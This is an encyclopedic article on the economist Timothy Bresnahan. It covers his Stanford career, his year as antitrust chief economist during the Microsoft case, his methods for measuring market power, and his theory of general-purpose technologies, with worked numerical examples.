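# Timothy Bresnahan: Career, Economic Research and Views on AI

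## Bresnahan's career and government service

Timothy Bresnahan (born 1953) is an American economist and an emeritus professor at Stanford University. His field is industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and why markets are structured as they are. He became known for his methods for measuring market power, which is a firm's ability to hold its price above the cost of producing one more unit, as the only hospital in a county usually can.

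People who study AI mostly cite him for something else. In 1995 he and Manuel Trajtenberg, an economist at Tel Aviv University, published a theory of general-purpose technologies: technologies that many sectors use, that keep improving, and that make innovation by their users more worthwhile. Electricity and the computer are standard examples. Economists who want to know how much AI will add to growth, and how long that will take, often begin by asking whether AI is a technology of this kind. Bresnahan took up the question himself in a 2024 article, "What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?", which appears in RePEc's *Timothy Bresnahan*, an online index of his papers. (GPT in that title abbreviates general-purpose technology and has nothing to do with OpenAI's models.)

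### Education and Stanford

Bresnahan studied economics and German at Haverford College (BA 1975) and then economics at Princeton (MA 1978, PhD 1980). RePEc Genealogy's *Timothy Bresnahan* lists Richard Quandt as his adviser. His thesis was titled *Three Essays on the American Automobile Oligopoly* (an oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers), and he kept returning to the car industry in his early papers. At Princeton he shared an office with Robert Porter, who became another founder of the modern empirical field. Bresnahan told the BBVA Foundation (2018) that they had wanted to turn the ideas of game theory into models that economists could test on real markets.

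Stanford hired Bresnahan as an assistant professor in 1979, before he finished his doctorate. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he became an associate professor in 1986, a full professor in 1991 and Landau Professor in Technology and the Economy in 2002, and chaired the economics department from 2004 to 2008. He also spent a year each at Harvard's business school (1986–87) and the Instituto de Análisis Económico in Spain (1993–94).

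Much of his work on computing came out of two Stanford research centers. From 1994 to 1998 he helped run the Stanford Computer Industry Project, at one point as its director, and led its research on how businesses use information technology. From 1989 he also held posts in a second center, which studied employment and growth, and he eventually directed it. This center was part of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The BBVA Foundation mistakenly dated his doctorate to 1978, the year of his master's degree, and mistakenly described him as the head of SIEPR. *Timothy Bresnahan Bio*, an older biographical note, confirms that he headed the employment and growth center within it.

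He is now Landau Professor Emeritus, a senior fellow emeritus at SIEPR and an emeritus professor by courtesy at Stanford's business school, according to SIEPR's *Timothy Bresnahan*. In 2025 he published a paper with Shane Greenstein and Pai-Ling Yin on the value of innovations. His research interests include white-collar automation and competition between computing platforms, "ancient and modern", according to the Stanford Department of Economics' *Timothy F. Bresnahan*.

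### Chief economist of the Antitrust Division

Bresnahan became chief economist of the Antitrust Division, the part of the US Department of Justice that enforces competition law, on July 1, 1999, while on leave from Stanford (*Antitrust Division Names New Deputy Assistant Attorney General for Economic Analysis*, 1999). The chief economist, formally a deputy assistant attorney general, supervises all of the division's economic analysis and directs its Economic Analysis Group, whose economists estimate, for example, how a proposed merger would affect prices. A year later Bresnahan returned to his professorship, and the Department of Justice (2000) named Joseph Farrell to replace him.

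That year fell in the middle of *United States v. Microsoft*, the government's suit over the market for personal computer operating systems. David Sibley, a University of Texas economist hired by the government for the case, later explained the economics in *Declaration of David S. Sibley*. Developers write mostly for the operating system with the most users, and users choose the one with the most software. This loop protects the leading system, and Microsoft held about 90 percent of the market from 1991 through 1997.

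Netscape's web browser and Java, a programming technology from Sun Microsystems, threatened to break the loop. Both were middleware, software on which other programs can run regardless of the underlying operating system. If developers wrote for the browser instead of for Windows, buyers would have less reason to care which operating system a computer had. The government accused Microsoft of using restrictive contracts and product design to prevent this.

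Other economists had worked on the case earlier. Daniel Rubinfeld was the division's chief economist during much of the investigation and part of the trial, and Franklin Fisher testified for the government, according to Fisher and Rubinfeld's *United States v. Microsoft*. The verdict and the remedy were still to come in 1999–2000. Shelanski and Sidak (2001) describe the sequence in *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries*. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson issued his findings of fact on November 5, 1999, and two weeks later appointed Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, as mediator. The two sides made their closing arguments on February 22, 2000, settlement talks failed, and on April 3 Jackson ruled that Microsoft had violated the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. On April 28 the government asked him to break the company in two. Jackson agreed that June and ordered Windows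 into one company and the rest of Microsoft, including its Office programs, into another. A former Microsoft employee recalls the decision from inside the company in Hardcore Software's *062. Split Up Microsoft*.

Bresnahan's own part in these events is poorly documented. SIEPR published his policy brief *The Microsoft Case* (2000) that October and introduced him as the division's former chief economist, "where he was involved in the Microsoft case", without giving details. His job covered all economic analysis in the division, which would include analysis of the remedy. But the government also turned to outside economists, including Carl Shapiro of Berkeley, who wrote one of the declarations that the Department of Justice filed with its breakup proposal. Shapiro argued that rules for Microsoft's conduct should cover broad categories of tactics and products, because nobody could predict the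 company's next move in such a fast-moving industry. None of these documents shows whether Bresnahan designed, favored or opposed the breakup.

In April 1998, more than a year before he became the division's chief economist, Bresnahan compared the pursuit of Microsoft to a dog chasing a fire truck, and asked what the dog does once it has caught the truck. He was speaking on a public panel, transcribed as Bresnahan, Liebowitz and colleagues' *Technology Innovation* (1998). The dog in his story was the Federal Trade Commission, the other US antitrust agency, and a friend on the commission had phoned to ask whether to go after Microsoft. Shelanski and Sidak, citing a chapter in a 1999 book, present the comparison as one Bresnahan made about the government's pursuit of Microsoft while he was chief economist. Because he had told the story before he took the job, it is not evidence that an insider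 doubted the case that went to trial. Shelanski and Sidak were arguing that the government had not justified a breakup, and Sidak disclosed that he had consulted for Microsoft.

The 1998 talk shows what Bresnahan thought before he joined the government. He said that for seven years he had advised antitrust agencies not to pursue Microsoft. He agreed that Microsoft had a monopoly and was trying aggressively to extend it, but he was not sure that any remedy could give the computer industry a better structure. He also thought the industry had its own check on monopoly, because software firms compete by trying to take one another's monopolies, as Microsoft had taken word processing from WordPerfect. An industry full of monopolies can therefore still be competitive, provided that strong outsiders keep arriving. Bresnahan even said that a Netscape monopoly in browsers would have made the industry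 more competitive. He worried that outsiders might stop arriving and leave one firm in control of most layers of computing, as IBM had once been.

By August 2001 Bresnahan was explaining why Microsoft's conduct had warranted a lawsuit. In *The Economics of the Microsoft Case* (2001), he described the government's case as the claim that Microsoft had suppressed Schumpeterian competition, in which firms unseat a dominant rival by inventing something better. He had changed his mind about suing, but perhaps not much about the economics, since someone who relies on outsiders to keep monopolists in check has good reason to object when a monopolist shuts them out.

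### The dispute over the settlement

A federal appeals court set the breakup order aside in June 2001, and Microsoft was never broken up. Buchanan criticized the decision in *Making Microsoft Play Nice* (2001), arguing that rules of conduct had not worked in the past. Jackson had accepted three of the government's four claims, but the appeals court upheld only one, that Microsoft had illegally maintained its operating system monopoly. By Sibley's count, the court agreed with 12 of Jackson's 20 findings of anticompetitive conduct.

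Later that year the Justice Department, now under a new administration, settled with Microsoft. The company accepted a broad ban on exclusive deals and on retaliation against companies that worked with its rivals. It also agreed to let computer makers change the Windows desktop and start-up sequence, and to disclose the Windows interfaces that its own middleware used so that competing products could work with Windows too.

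Bresnahan objected to the settlement almost at once, in an article titled "A Remedy that Falls Short of Restoring Competition" in the December 2001 issue of the magazine *Antitrust*. In September 2002 he published *Why the Microsoft settlement won't work* in *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers. He saw an "excellent chance" that Microsoft would "win, despite losing", because little would stop it from returning to the tactics that had provoked the suit. His CV also lists a friend-of-the-court brief in the case, which he signed with five other former chief economists of the division, including Rubinfeld. The entry appears among items from 2001 and 2002 but does not give its date or the stage of the case, so it is weak evidence of what the six thought about the settlement.

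Sibley defended the settlement for the government in early 2002. He argued that an antitrust remedy should stop the illegal conduct, keep it from recurring and restore competitive conditions. It should address Microsoft's conduct, not the monopoly itself, because the feedback loop between users and developers can make an operating system dominant without any wrongdoing. Netscape and Java had been only a "nascent" threat, and nobody could say whether or when they would have eroded the Windows monopoly. Restoring competition therefore meant restoring the chance that some middleware would threaten Windows again. Microsoft had already won the browser war, so the settlement defined middleware broadly enough to include email, media players and instant messaging. Sibley warned that stricter proposals would create a slow and litigious regulatory program that both Microsoft and its competitors could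 manipulate.

Other economists objected to the settlement. Rebecca Henderson of MIT, who later wrote with Bresnahan on the histories of IBM and Microsoft, told the court in her *Tunney Act Submission* (2002) that the terms did almost nothing to repair the harm Microsoft had done. Joseph Stiglitz and Jason Furman wanted a remedy that would lower the barrier to entry around Windows, according to the CCIA, a computer and communications trade group that opposed the settlement.

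Bresnahan's warning in *Spectrum* rested on a forecast that Sibley did not share. Bresnahan expected Microsoft's old tactics to return, while Sibley thought the remaining loopholes were either unimportant or not worth Microsoft's while to exploit. Bresnahan's position is compatible with his doubts of 1998. He could believe that no court order would restructure the computer industry and still want one that held a proven offender to the rules. The courts sided with the government, and the appeals court upheld the remedy in 2004.

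### Collaborators and students

Bresnahan has done much of his research with co-authors, and the same names recur over decades in the RePEc index:

- Peter Reiss: when new firms enter a market that has few sellers, and how much competition they bring.
- Jonathan Baker: how to measure the market power of a single firm and forecast the effects of a merger, with the beer industry as their main example.
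- Manuel Trajtenberg: the theory of general-purpose technologies.
- Shane Greenstein: the structure of the computer industry, and what business users must invent for themselves before computers pay off.
- Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt: firm-level evidence on how information technology, workplace organization and the demand for skilled labor are connected.
- Pai-Ling Yin: the spread of web browsers, the economics of mobile apps, and the adoption of new technology at work.

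Greenstein and Yin began as his doctoral students. His CV lists thirty people for whom he was principal adviser, including several who went on to study innovation and digital markets. Bronwyn Hall, who finished in 1988, later co-edited the *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation*, for which Bresnahan wrote the chapter on general-purpose technologies. Scott Stern worked with him and Trajtenberg to study who profited from innovation in personal computers in the late 1980s. Catherine Tucker, now at MIT, is known for research on online advertising and privacy.

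### Honors, editing and paid work

In February 2018 the BBVA Foundation gave its Frontiers of Knowledge Award in economics to Bresnahan, Porter and Ariel Pakes of Harvard for founding and shaping empirical industrial organization. The jury noted that antitrust authorities in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere use the models the three developed. Bresnahan named his beer study with Baker as his favorite example and said its methods now underlie almost all merger reviews by antitrust agencies.

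He has been a fellow of the Econometric Society since 1990 and is a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Between 1984 and 1998 he held various editorial roles at the *RAND Journal of Economics*, a leading journal of industrial organization. He and the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow were founding editors of the *Annual Review of Economics*, which first appeared in 2009.

He has also done paid work in antitrust disputes, which is relevant when weighing his opinions on competition policy. In April 2015 Cornerstone Research (2015), which supplies economists as consultants and expert witnesses, announced that he had renewed his affiliation as a senior advisor. He had testified in numerous cases, including a consumer class action over Whirlpool washing machines, and had consulted on Google's purchases of AdMob and ITA Software, Intel's purchase of McAfee and CoStar's purchase of LoopNet.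 Cornerstone did not say who had hired him for the mergers. In 2018 he told the BBVA Foundation that he and his colleagues were still advising governments too, on large information technology companies that may come to dominate their markets. The four mergers date from 2009 or later, so they have more bearing on his statements about today's technology companies than on his objections to the Microsoft settlement.

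## How Bresnahan measured market power

Antitrust cases often depend on whether a firm has market power, which is hard to detect because economists can observe prices but rarely marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A high price may mean that a firm has market power, or only that its product is expensive to make.

Bresnahan looked for evidence of market power in how prices and quantities moved rather than in company accounts, which can be misleading. A carmaker, for example, spends heavily on factories and new designs, and its accountants spread those costs over many years. In a year of high sales, its accounts will show high profits even if it has cut its prices close to marginal cost.

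### Telling competition from monopoly

A monopolist that wants to sell one more unit must lower its price a little on everything it sells. It gains the price of the extra unit, P, and loses Q·|dP/dQ|, where Q is the quantity it sells and |dP/dQ| is the slope of the demand curve, the price cut needed to sell one more unit. It keeps expanding until the net gain only just covers marginal cost. A firm in a perfectly competitive market takes the price as given and ignores the loss. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, put both cases into one equation, called the supply relation:

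P = MC(Q) + λ·Q·|dP/dQ|

The conduct parameter, λ, is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly or a perfect cartel. It is 1/n in Cournot competition, where n identical firms each choose an output while taking the others' outputs as given.

Price can rise with quantity either because marginal cost is rising or because λ is above 0, and the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q. A competitive industry with a marginal cost of 20 + Q sells 40 units at a price of 60. A monopolist with a constant marginal cost of 20 earns 100 − 2Q in added revenue from each extra unit, so it also sells 40 units at 60. If demand shifts up to P = 120 − Q, both sell 50 units at 70. Any parallel shift in demand leads to the same price and quantity in both industries, because both follow the line P = 20 + Q.

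If the demand curve now rotates around the original point, so that P = 80 − Q/2, buyers become more sensitive to price. The competitive industry still produces 40 units, because price still equals marginal cost there. The monopolist now needs only half as large a price cut to sell each extra unit, so it expands to 60 units at a price of 50.

| Demand | Competition, MC = 20 + Q | Monopoly, MC = 20 |
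|---|---|---|
| P = 100 − Q | Q = 40, P = 60 | Q = 40, P = 60 |
| P = 120 − Q (parallel shift) | Q = 50, P = 70 | Q = 50, P = 70 |
| P = 80 − Q/2 (rotation) | Q = 40, P = 60 | Q = 60, P = 50 |

Bresnahan showed that economists can estimate λ without any cost or profit data, as long as they observe something that changes the slope of demand as well as its level. He suggested using the price of a substitute product. They also need something that shifts costs, such as the price of an input, to estimate the demand curve. Once they know how the slope of demand varies, they can estimate λ by measuring how strongly price depends on the product of quantity and that slope.

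Other economists have since tested this reasoning. Lawrence Lau worked out the conditions for recovering λ when demand is curved in a companion paper. *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2024) corrected problems in Lau's version and confirmed the central point that λ can be recovered if and only if some variable rotates demand in Bresnahan's sense. In 2012 Perloff and Shen objected that in the simple linear model the relevant variables move together too closely to separate their effects. *Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (2023) supported Bresnahan with simulations in which the estimates became accurate once the samples were larger and the supply equation properly included the variables that shift demand. To use the method, a researcher still has to find a real variable that rotates demand.

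Work like this grew into what the BBVA Foundation's jury called the "new empirical industrial organization". Bresnahan surveyed it in a 1989 chapter for the *Handbook of Industrial Organization*, where he argued that λ describes firms' behavior satisfactorily only in special cases such as perfect competition, Cournot and monopoly. A λ of 0.4, for example, indicates how far price is above marginal cost but does not correspond to any particular way of competing.

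### The 1955 car price war

American carmakers produced 7.94 million cars in the 1955 model year, about 40 percent more than the average of 1954 and 1956. The economy was growing, which would have raised demand, but quality-adjusted car prices fell. The economist Paul Samuelson reportedly told students that he would flunk any econometrics paper that claimed to explain 1955. In *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry*, Bresnahan (1987) tested whether tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement, had broken down for that one year. He had first explored this explanation in his doctoral thesis.

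He did this by comparing complete models of the industry, without estimating λ. His models rank cars by quality, and each car competes mainly with the ones just above and below it. If the companies are competing, Ford has to price a car close to marginal cost when General Motors sells a nearly identical one, but General Motors can keep a higher margin on a car when it also makes the cars ranked next to it. If the companies are colluding, it hardly matters who makes those neighboring cars. General Motors dominated the large-car end of the market while all the big companies sold small cars, so a price war should have lowered small-car prices the most. Buyers did shift toward smaller, cheaper cars that year.

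Bresnahan collected list prices, production figures and physical characteristics for 80 to 85 car models a year. For each year he fitted a collusive model, a competitive model and two others included mainly as a check. One of these two treated every car model as the product of a separate firm, and the other predicted prices from a car's features without assuming that firms maximize profit. He then ran Cox tests, which reject a model if a rival model can explain what it leaves unexplained. The tests rejected every model except the collusive one for 1954 and 1956, and every model except the competitive one for 1955.

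He estimated each year separately, so the high output of 1955 did not by itself favor the competitive model. The estimates of costs and tastes also stay similar across the three years if conduct changes in 1955, but if conduct stays fixed, some taste parameters have to change about tenfold that year and then change back.

Bresnahan calculated that if carmakers had continued to collude, they would have sold 7.1 million cars in 1955 instead of 7.9 million. That would still have been 25.5 percent above the average of the neighboring years, so demand explains more of the boom than the price war does, although demand alone cannot explain the fall in prices.

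The models are highly simplified. They treat cars as if they did not last, so Bresnahan added the stock of similar used cars to the equations and found that his test results did not change. He conceded that nobody had proved that the statistical theory behind the tests holds for models like his, and that the models did not account for everything in the data. The tests also cannot show what started the price war or why it ended.

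### What small towns reveal about competition

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, found a way to study competition without data on prices, quantities or costs. They asked how many people a town needs to support one dentist, two dentists and so on.

Suppose N firms split S customers equally, each firm has fixed costs of F, and each customer yields a profit of v before fixed costs. The firms break even when (S/N)·v = F, so each needs F/v customers. If a second dentist does not affect v, two dentists need a town twice as large as one dentist does. If competition halves v, each dentist needs twice as many customers, so the town has to be four times as large. Bresnahan and Reiss called the necessary market size the entry threshold. Dividing it by the number of firms gives the per-firm threshold. The ratio of one per-firm threshold to the previous one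 is 1 if the extra firm leaves profit per customer unchanged, and higher if the extra firm reduces it.

They studied 202 isolated places, typically county seats in the western United States. Each was at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people and more than 100 miles from any city of 100,000. They counted firms using telephone books and trade lists, and visited some of the towns to check. A town needed about 500 people to support its first druggist or tire dealer, and 700 to 900 to support its first doctor or dentist. The ratios below come from simplified versions of their model that drop variables with little influence.

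| Trade | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Dentists | 1.76 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Druggists | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Tire dealers | 1.85 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Plumbers | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

Each of two tire dealers, for example, needed 1.85 times as many customers as a lone dealer, so a town had to be 3.7 times as large to support both. According to Ellison (2022), in the MIT course slides *Entry*, profit per customer falls by 40 to 50 percent when a second firm arrives, in every trade but plumbing. Bresnahan and Reiss had expected competition to build up more gradually. They concluded that in markets with up to five firms, almost all the change in competition comes when the second or third firm enters.

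A ratio of 1 means only that one more firm changes little, not that three firms are enough for full competition. A cartel that admitted each newcomer would produce the same ratio. Bresnahan and Reiss therefore had an interviewer phone 165 tire dealers and ask the price of a common tire. After adjusting for brand and quality, they found prices about 8 percent lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one. Prices in the San Francisco Bay Area were another 20 percent lower, so competition in the small towns had leveled off well short of the big-city level.

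The tire prices also fit the thresholds imperfectly. Prices were about the same with one dealer as with two and fell with the third, whereas the thresholds rose most with the second. Higher fixed costs for later entrants could explain part of the difference. When Bresnahan and Reiss assumed equal fixed costs, the tire dealers' ratio for the second firm dropped to 1.32, but their tests rejected that assumption in every trade except plumbing.

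Ellison raises two further problems. In a shrinking town, firms that have already paid to set up may stay even though no new firm would enter, so the number of firms can be misleading. Plumbers are also hard to count when a local handyman does some plumbing on the side. But he calls the idea of inferring profits from entry "tremendously influential".

### Beer and the effects of mergers

A merger raises prices most easily when the two firms sell close substitutes. Measuring substitution directly requires estimating how each brand's sales respond to its own price and to every other brand's price, which means a hundred estimates for ten brands. In the 1980s, Jonathan Baker and Bresnahan developed a shortcut. They used cost changes specific to one firm to estimate its residual demand curve, which shows how much the firm can sell at each price after its rivals have reacted. A firm has little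 market power if a small price rise would lose it nearly all its sales.

Baker and Bresnahan applied the method to American brewing from 1962 to 1982. Pabst and Coors had similar shares of national sales, but Pabst had almost no power over its price and Coors had a good deal. The market leader, Anheuser-Busch, had little after 1975, when Miller changed the nature of competition in the industry. Baker (1997) later explained that Anheuser-Busch would have had little reason to raise prices after buying either of the smaller brewers, which market shares alone would not have shown. Coors had few close competitors, and Budweiser, Anheuser-Busch's main brand, was not one of them. Pabst had so many that losing one would have made little difference.

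Bresnahan's statement that this work underlies almost all merger reviews is truer of the general approach than of the specific technique. Baker, then director of the Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics, wrote that chances to use econometrics in merger reviews arose "only occasionally", mostly for branded consumer products, though the results were often influential. Residual demand was one of three popular methods at the time. In the 1990s, Carl Shapiro described a rapid change at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. When makers of differentiated products proposed to merge, its economists now typically estimated consumer demand to find out whether the merged firm would raise prices on its own. Nevo (2000) used a more detailed model of demand to evaluate mergers between breakfast cereal makers, and cites Baker and Bresnahan's 1985 paper among several forerunners.

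Baker regarded simulated price rises as a guide to how strong the incentive to raise prices would be, and warned against treating them as forecasts. The choice of time period also matters because, if shoppers stock up during promotions, weekly sales figures can exaggerate how many customers a lasting price rise would drive away and understate how many would switch to the other merging firm's brand.

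A merger in the beer industry later put this kind of analysis to a hard test. When Miller and Coors proposed to combine their American operations in 2007, the Justice Department concluded that prices were unlikely to rise much. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing*, the department expected shipping costs to fall and found that Miller and Coors competed mainly with Anheuser-Busch, not with each other. But soon after the merger, retail prices for both MillerCoors and Anheuser-Busch beers jumped by more than could be explained if the companies were setting prices independently. The two companies may have begun to coordinate, which an analysis would miss if it assumed that firms compete the same way after a merger as before.

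The evidence on the merger's overall effect is mixed. In *Efficiencies Brewed*, Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg (2013) compared regions and found that higher concentration raised prices by about 2 percent on average, while cost savings lowered them by nearly as much. Such a comparison would miss a price rise common to all regions, so both findings could be right.

### The Corts critique and current methods

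Corts (1999) raised the main objection to conduct parameters in *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power*. The 1982 method estimates firms' margins from how prices respond to changes in demand. This works if firms treat each period separately, but colluding firms also have to consider what will happen later if one of them cheats.

The estimate can be far off. For example, suppose colluding firms with a marginal cost of 20 hold their price at 50 regardless of the level or slope of demand. A competitive industry with a marginal cost of 50 would behave in the same way, so an economist who sees only prices and quantities will estimate λ to be 0. Yet the colluding firms make 30 on every unit, and if demand is P = 100 − Q, their true margin corresponds to a λ of 0.6.

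Real collusion can mislead economists in subtler ways. Firms gain the most from undercutting one another while demand is temporarily high, so a cartel may have to lower its price in a boom to stop its members from doing so. The 1955 price war, which came in a good year for the economy, would fit that pattern. In a study of sugar refining, Genesove and Mullin restate the objection in statistical terms. They note that conduct can vary over time without biasing the estimate of its average, provided that it does not vary with the cost and demand changes the economist relies on, but under dynamic collusion it may vary with them.

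The critique applies most directly to estimates of λ, and none of Bresnahan's three applications reports one. The car study is still somewhat vulnerable because it analyzed each year separately and tested competition only against full collusion, with firms acting as a single monopolist, so it could have missed partial collusion.

Some economists tried to repair the conduct parameter. Puller (2009), in *Estimation of competitive conduct when firms are efficiently colluding*, derived an estimator that remains valid when firms collude as profitably as they can without giving any firm a reason to cheat. Fan and Sullivan (2019) replaced λ with the weights that each firm places on its rivals' profits and on what it could earn by cheating, and let the weights change with market conditions. The only case they found in which their model matches the older one requires identical products, identical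 firms and linear demand.

Most current work on market power starts with different methods from Bresnahan's. *Markups, Market Power, and Mergers*, an online textbook chapter, describes two main ways to measure markups. In the demand approach, economists estimate how buyers switch between products, assume a form of competition and work out the marginal costs at which the observed prices would maximize profit. Ariel Pakes, who shared the 2018 award with Bresnahan, helped develop the standard demand models. In the production approach, economists use firms' accounts to compare how much an input adds to output with how much firms spend on it. To study a merger, economists often begin with a quick calculation of the merging firms' incentive to raise prices and then run a full simulation.

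Both approaches to markups require assumptions about how firms behave, so economists also test those assumptions by comparing specific models of conduct. Bresnahan's 1987 car study did the same, and in that respect it is closer to current practice than his 1982 method.

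## The theory of general-purpose technologies

For much of the twentieth century, most formal models of economic growth treated technology as a single number that raised the output from an economy's labor and capital. Economic historians wrote about particular inventions, such as the steam engine, and how they changed industries and cities. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, brought some of the historians' view into a formal model. They asked why a few technologies seem to drive whole eras of growth, and whether a market economy gets as much out of them as it could. The *Journal of Econometrics* published the paper in 1995.

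### Three properties

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that is widely used, keeps improving, and makes its users' own research more productive as it improves. They called the last property "innovational complementarities."

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's main modern example was the semiconductor. The first transistors went into hearing aids, then radios, and later televisions and computers, products whose makers had little else in common. In about ten years, Intel went from making the processor in the first IBM personal computers to making one with more than a million transistors. Better chips made it worthwhile for other firms to develop products such as camcorders and CT scanners.

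The electric motor is an older example. It supplied 4.5 percent of the horsepower in US manufacturing in 1899 and 82 percent in 1929, according to figures Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing*.

Cheaper power was probably the smaller part of electricity's benefit to factories, since energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Steam-powered factories drove their machines through belts and rotating shafts, which limited where the machines could stand. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes the change in three stages. Factory owners first used a large electric motor to turn the existing shafts, then gave each group of machines a smaller motor and a shorter shaft, and finally gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and spend less on moving materials, which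 accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. The new layouts were the users' own innovation, and they depended on having a motor for every machine.

Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, measured the benefits of electrification using records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. Between 1905 and 1926, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to mills that did not, and extra machinery and energy explain little of the rise in output per worker. This is consistent with the idea that reorganization mattered, but it is only indirect evidence.

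The three properties do not sharply separate general-purpose technologies from others, because most technologies have each property to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) point out in *General Purpose Technologies*. They found that electricity spread more widely and evenly across industries than information technology, but the price of information technology fell at least 100 times as fast. Economists still use much the same criteria, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) apply them to generative AI in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*.

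### How the model works

In the basic version of the model, innovation happens in a single round. Each application sector, an industry that buys the general-purpose technology and innovates on top of it, takes the technology's price w and quality z as given. It chooses its own technology level T to maximize

π(w, z, T) − C(T)

where π is the sector's profit before research costs and C(T) is the cost of the research needed to reach T. For a manufacturer of personal computers, z would include the speed of the microprocessor, and T would be the performance of the finished computer.

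Innovational complementarity means that the cross-effect of z and T on profit, ∂²π/∂z∂T, is positive. A better processor raises the return on further improvements to the computer, so computer makers do more research. The processor maker chooses z, pays for its own research, and earns w minus its production cost on every unit it sells. Better computers increase the demand for processor quality, which gives the processor maker a reason to raise z again. A higher z also brings in application sectors for which the technology was not good enough before.

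Neither the makers of a general-purpose technology nor the industries that use it collect the full value of their innovations. A chip maker that improves its product makes its customers' research more profitable, and a customer that improves its own product buys more chips, but each keeps only part of the gain. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called this the vertical externality. The industries that use the technology, known as application sectors, also affect one another through a horizontal externality. If carmakers start buying more chips, chip makers have more reason to invest in quality, and hearing-aid makers benefit without having done anything.

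The horizontal externality could explain why large, demanding customers have mattered so much in the history of technology. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department was willing to pay for electronic components well beyond what manufacturers could then produce, and it took on part of the risk by guaranteeing purchases. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggested that this may have started the cycle of improvement that later benefited other buyers. They thought private customers could also play this role. IBM and the Bell telephone system contributed to basic advances in microelectronics, and in the nineteenth century railroads and steamships created demand for better materials.

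No single price can reward both sides fully. If the maker charges only its marginal cost, users have the right incentive to innovate, but the maker earns nothing to spend on research. If it could charge every user the most that user would pay, it would receive the full social return on quality, and users would gain nothing from their own research. Any price in between leaves at least one side with too little incentive. Breaking up the maker's monopoly would therefore not solve the problem.

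Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's main proposition is that when the producer of a general-purpose technology and the sectors that use it trade without coordinating their research, the quality of the technology (z) and the level of technology in every sector (T) end up lower than would be best for society. The technology may also spread to fewer sectors. Such a market can have several possible outcomes, some with more innovation than others, but even the best of them falls short of the social optimum.

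The proof assumes that the maker gains no more from a small improvement in quality than all its users do together. This assumption could fail because a seller with market power cares about how quality affects its marginal sales, and that effect may differ from the value of quality to its customers as a whole. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found the assumption plausible because it implies that the maker's share of the total benefit does not grow as quality rises. They noted that the result might hold without it, but they could not determine when.

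### A numerical illustration

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the two sides hold each other back. Suppose each of two application sectors creates a value of z + T + zT/2, where the last term is the complementarity, and shares that value equally with the maker. Research costs each sector T²/2 and the maker z².

When a sector raises T, value rises at a rate of 1 + z/2, and the sector keeps half of that increase. Its marginal research cost is T, so it chooses T = 1/2 + z/4. The maker collects half the value from each of two sectors, so its marginal gain from raising z is 1 + T/2. Its marginal cost is 2z, so it chooses z = 1/2 + T/4. Both conditions hold only when z = T = 2/3.

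A planner who counted all of the value would set T = 1 + z/2 and z = 1 + T/2, which gives z = T = 2. If the market started at that level, each sector would cut T to 1. The maker would then cut z to 0.75, the sectors would cut T to 0.69, and both would keep falling toward 2/3.

| | Market: z and T | Optimum: z and T | Market: net surplus | Optimum: net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With complementarity | 2/3 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 |
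| Without the zT/2 term | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Even without complementarity, innovation reaches only half its best level, because each side keeps only half the value it creates. With complementarity, innovation reaches only a third of its best level, because each side also innovates less in response to the other's low level of innovation.

If a third, identical sector were added, the maker would raise z from 0.67 to 1.03, the two original sectors would raise T from 0.67 to 0.76, and their profits after research costs would grow by about 45 percent. These gains are a horizontal externality because a sector deciding whether to adopt the technology has no reason to consider how its choice benefits the others.

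### Patents, contracts and foresight

When Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were writing, some scholars and industry advocates wanted to help American chip makers by strengthening intellectual property protection, limiting foreign competition and relaxing antitrust rules. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg replied that these measures could not be judged only by their effect on chip makers, because letting chip makers keep more of the value can weaken chip users' incentives.

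In the numerical example, suppose a new law raises the maker's share of the value from half to three quarters. Quality z rises from 0.67 to 0.89, but the users' T falls from 0.67 to 0.36, and net surplus drops from 2.2 to 1.9. If the maker had started with only a quarter of the value, raising its share to half would have raised net surplus from 1.9 to 2.2. So whether stronger patent protection helps depends on which side has too little incentive to begin with.

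Research contracts are another possible remedy. If the maker and one application sector could sign a binding agreement to maximize their joint profit, both would innovate more, and other sectors would gain too. But each sector would rather let someone else sign, and such contracts are hard to enforce. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought IBM and AT&T had once partly coordinated innovation by using their dominance to guide the work of firms around them. By the early 1990s both companies' markets had more competition, and firms relied on alliances, industry standards and public announcements to coordinate their plans.

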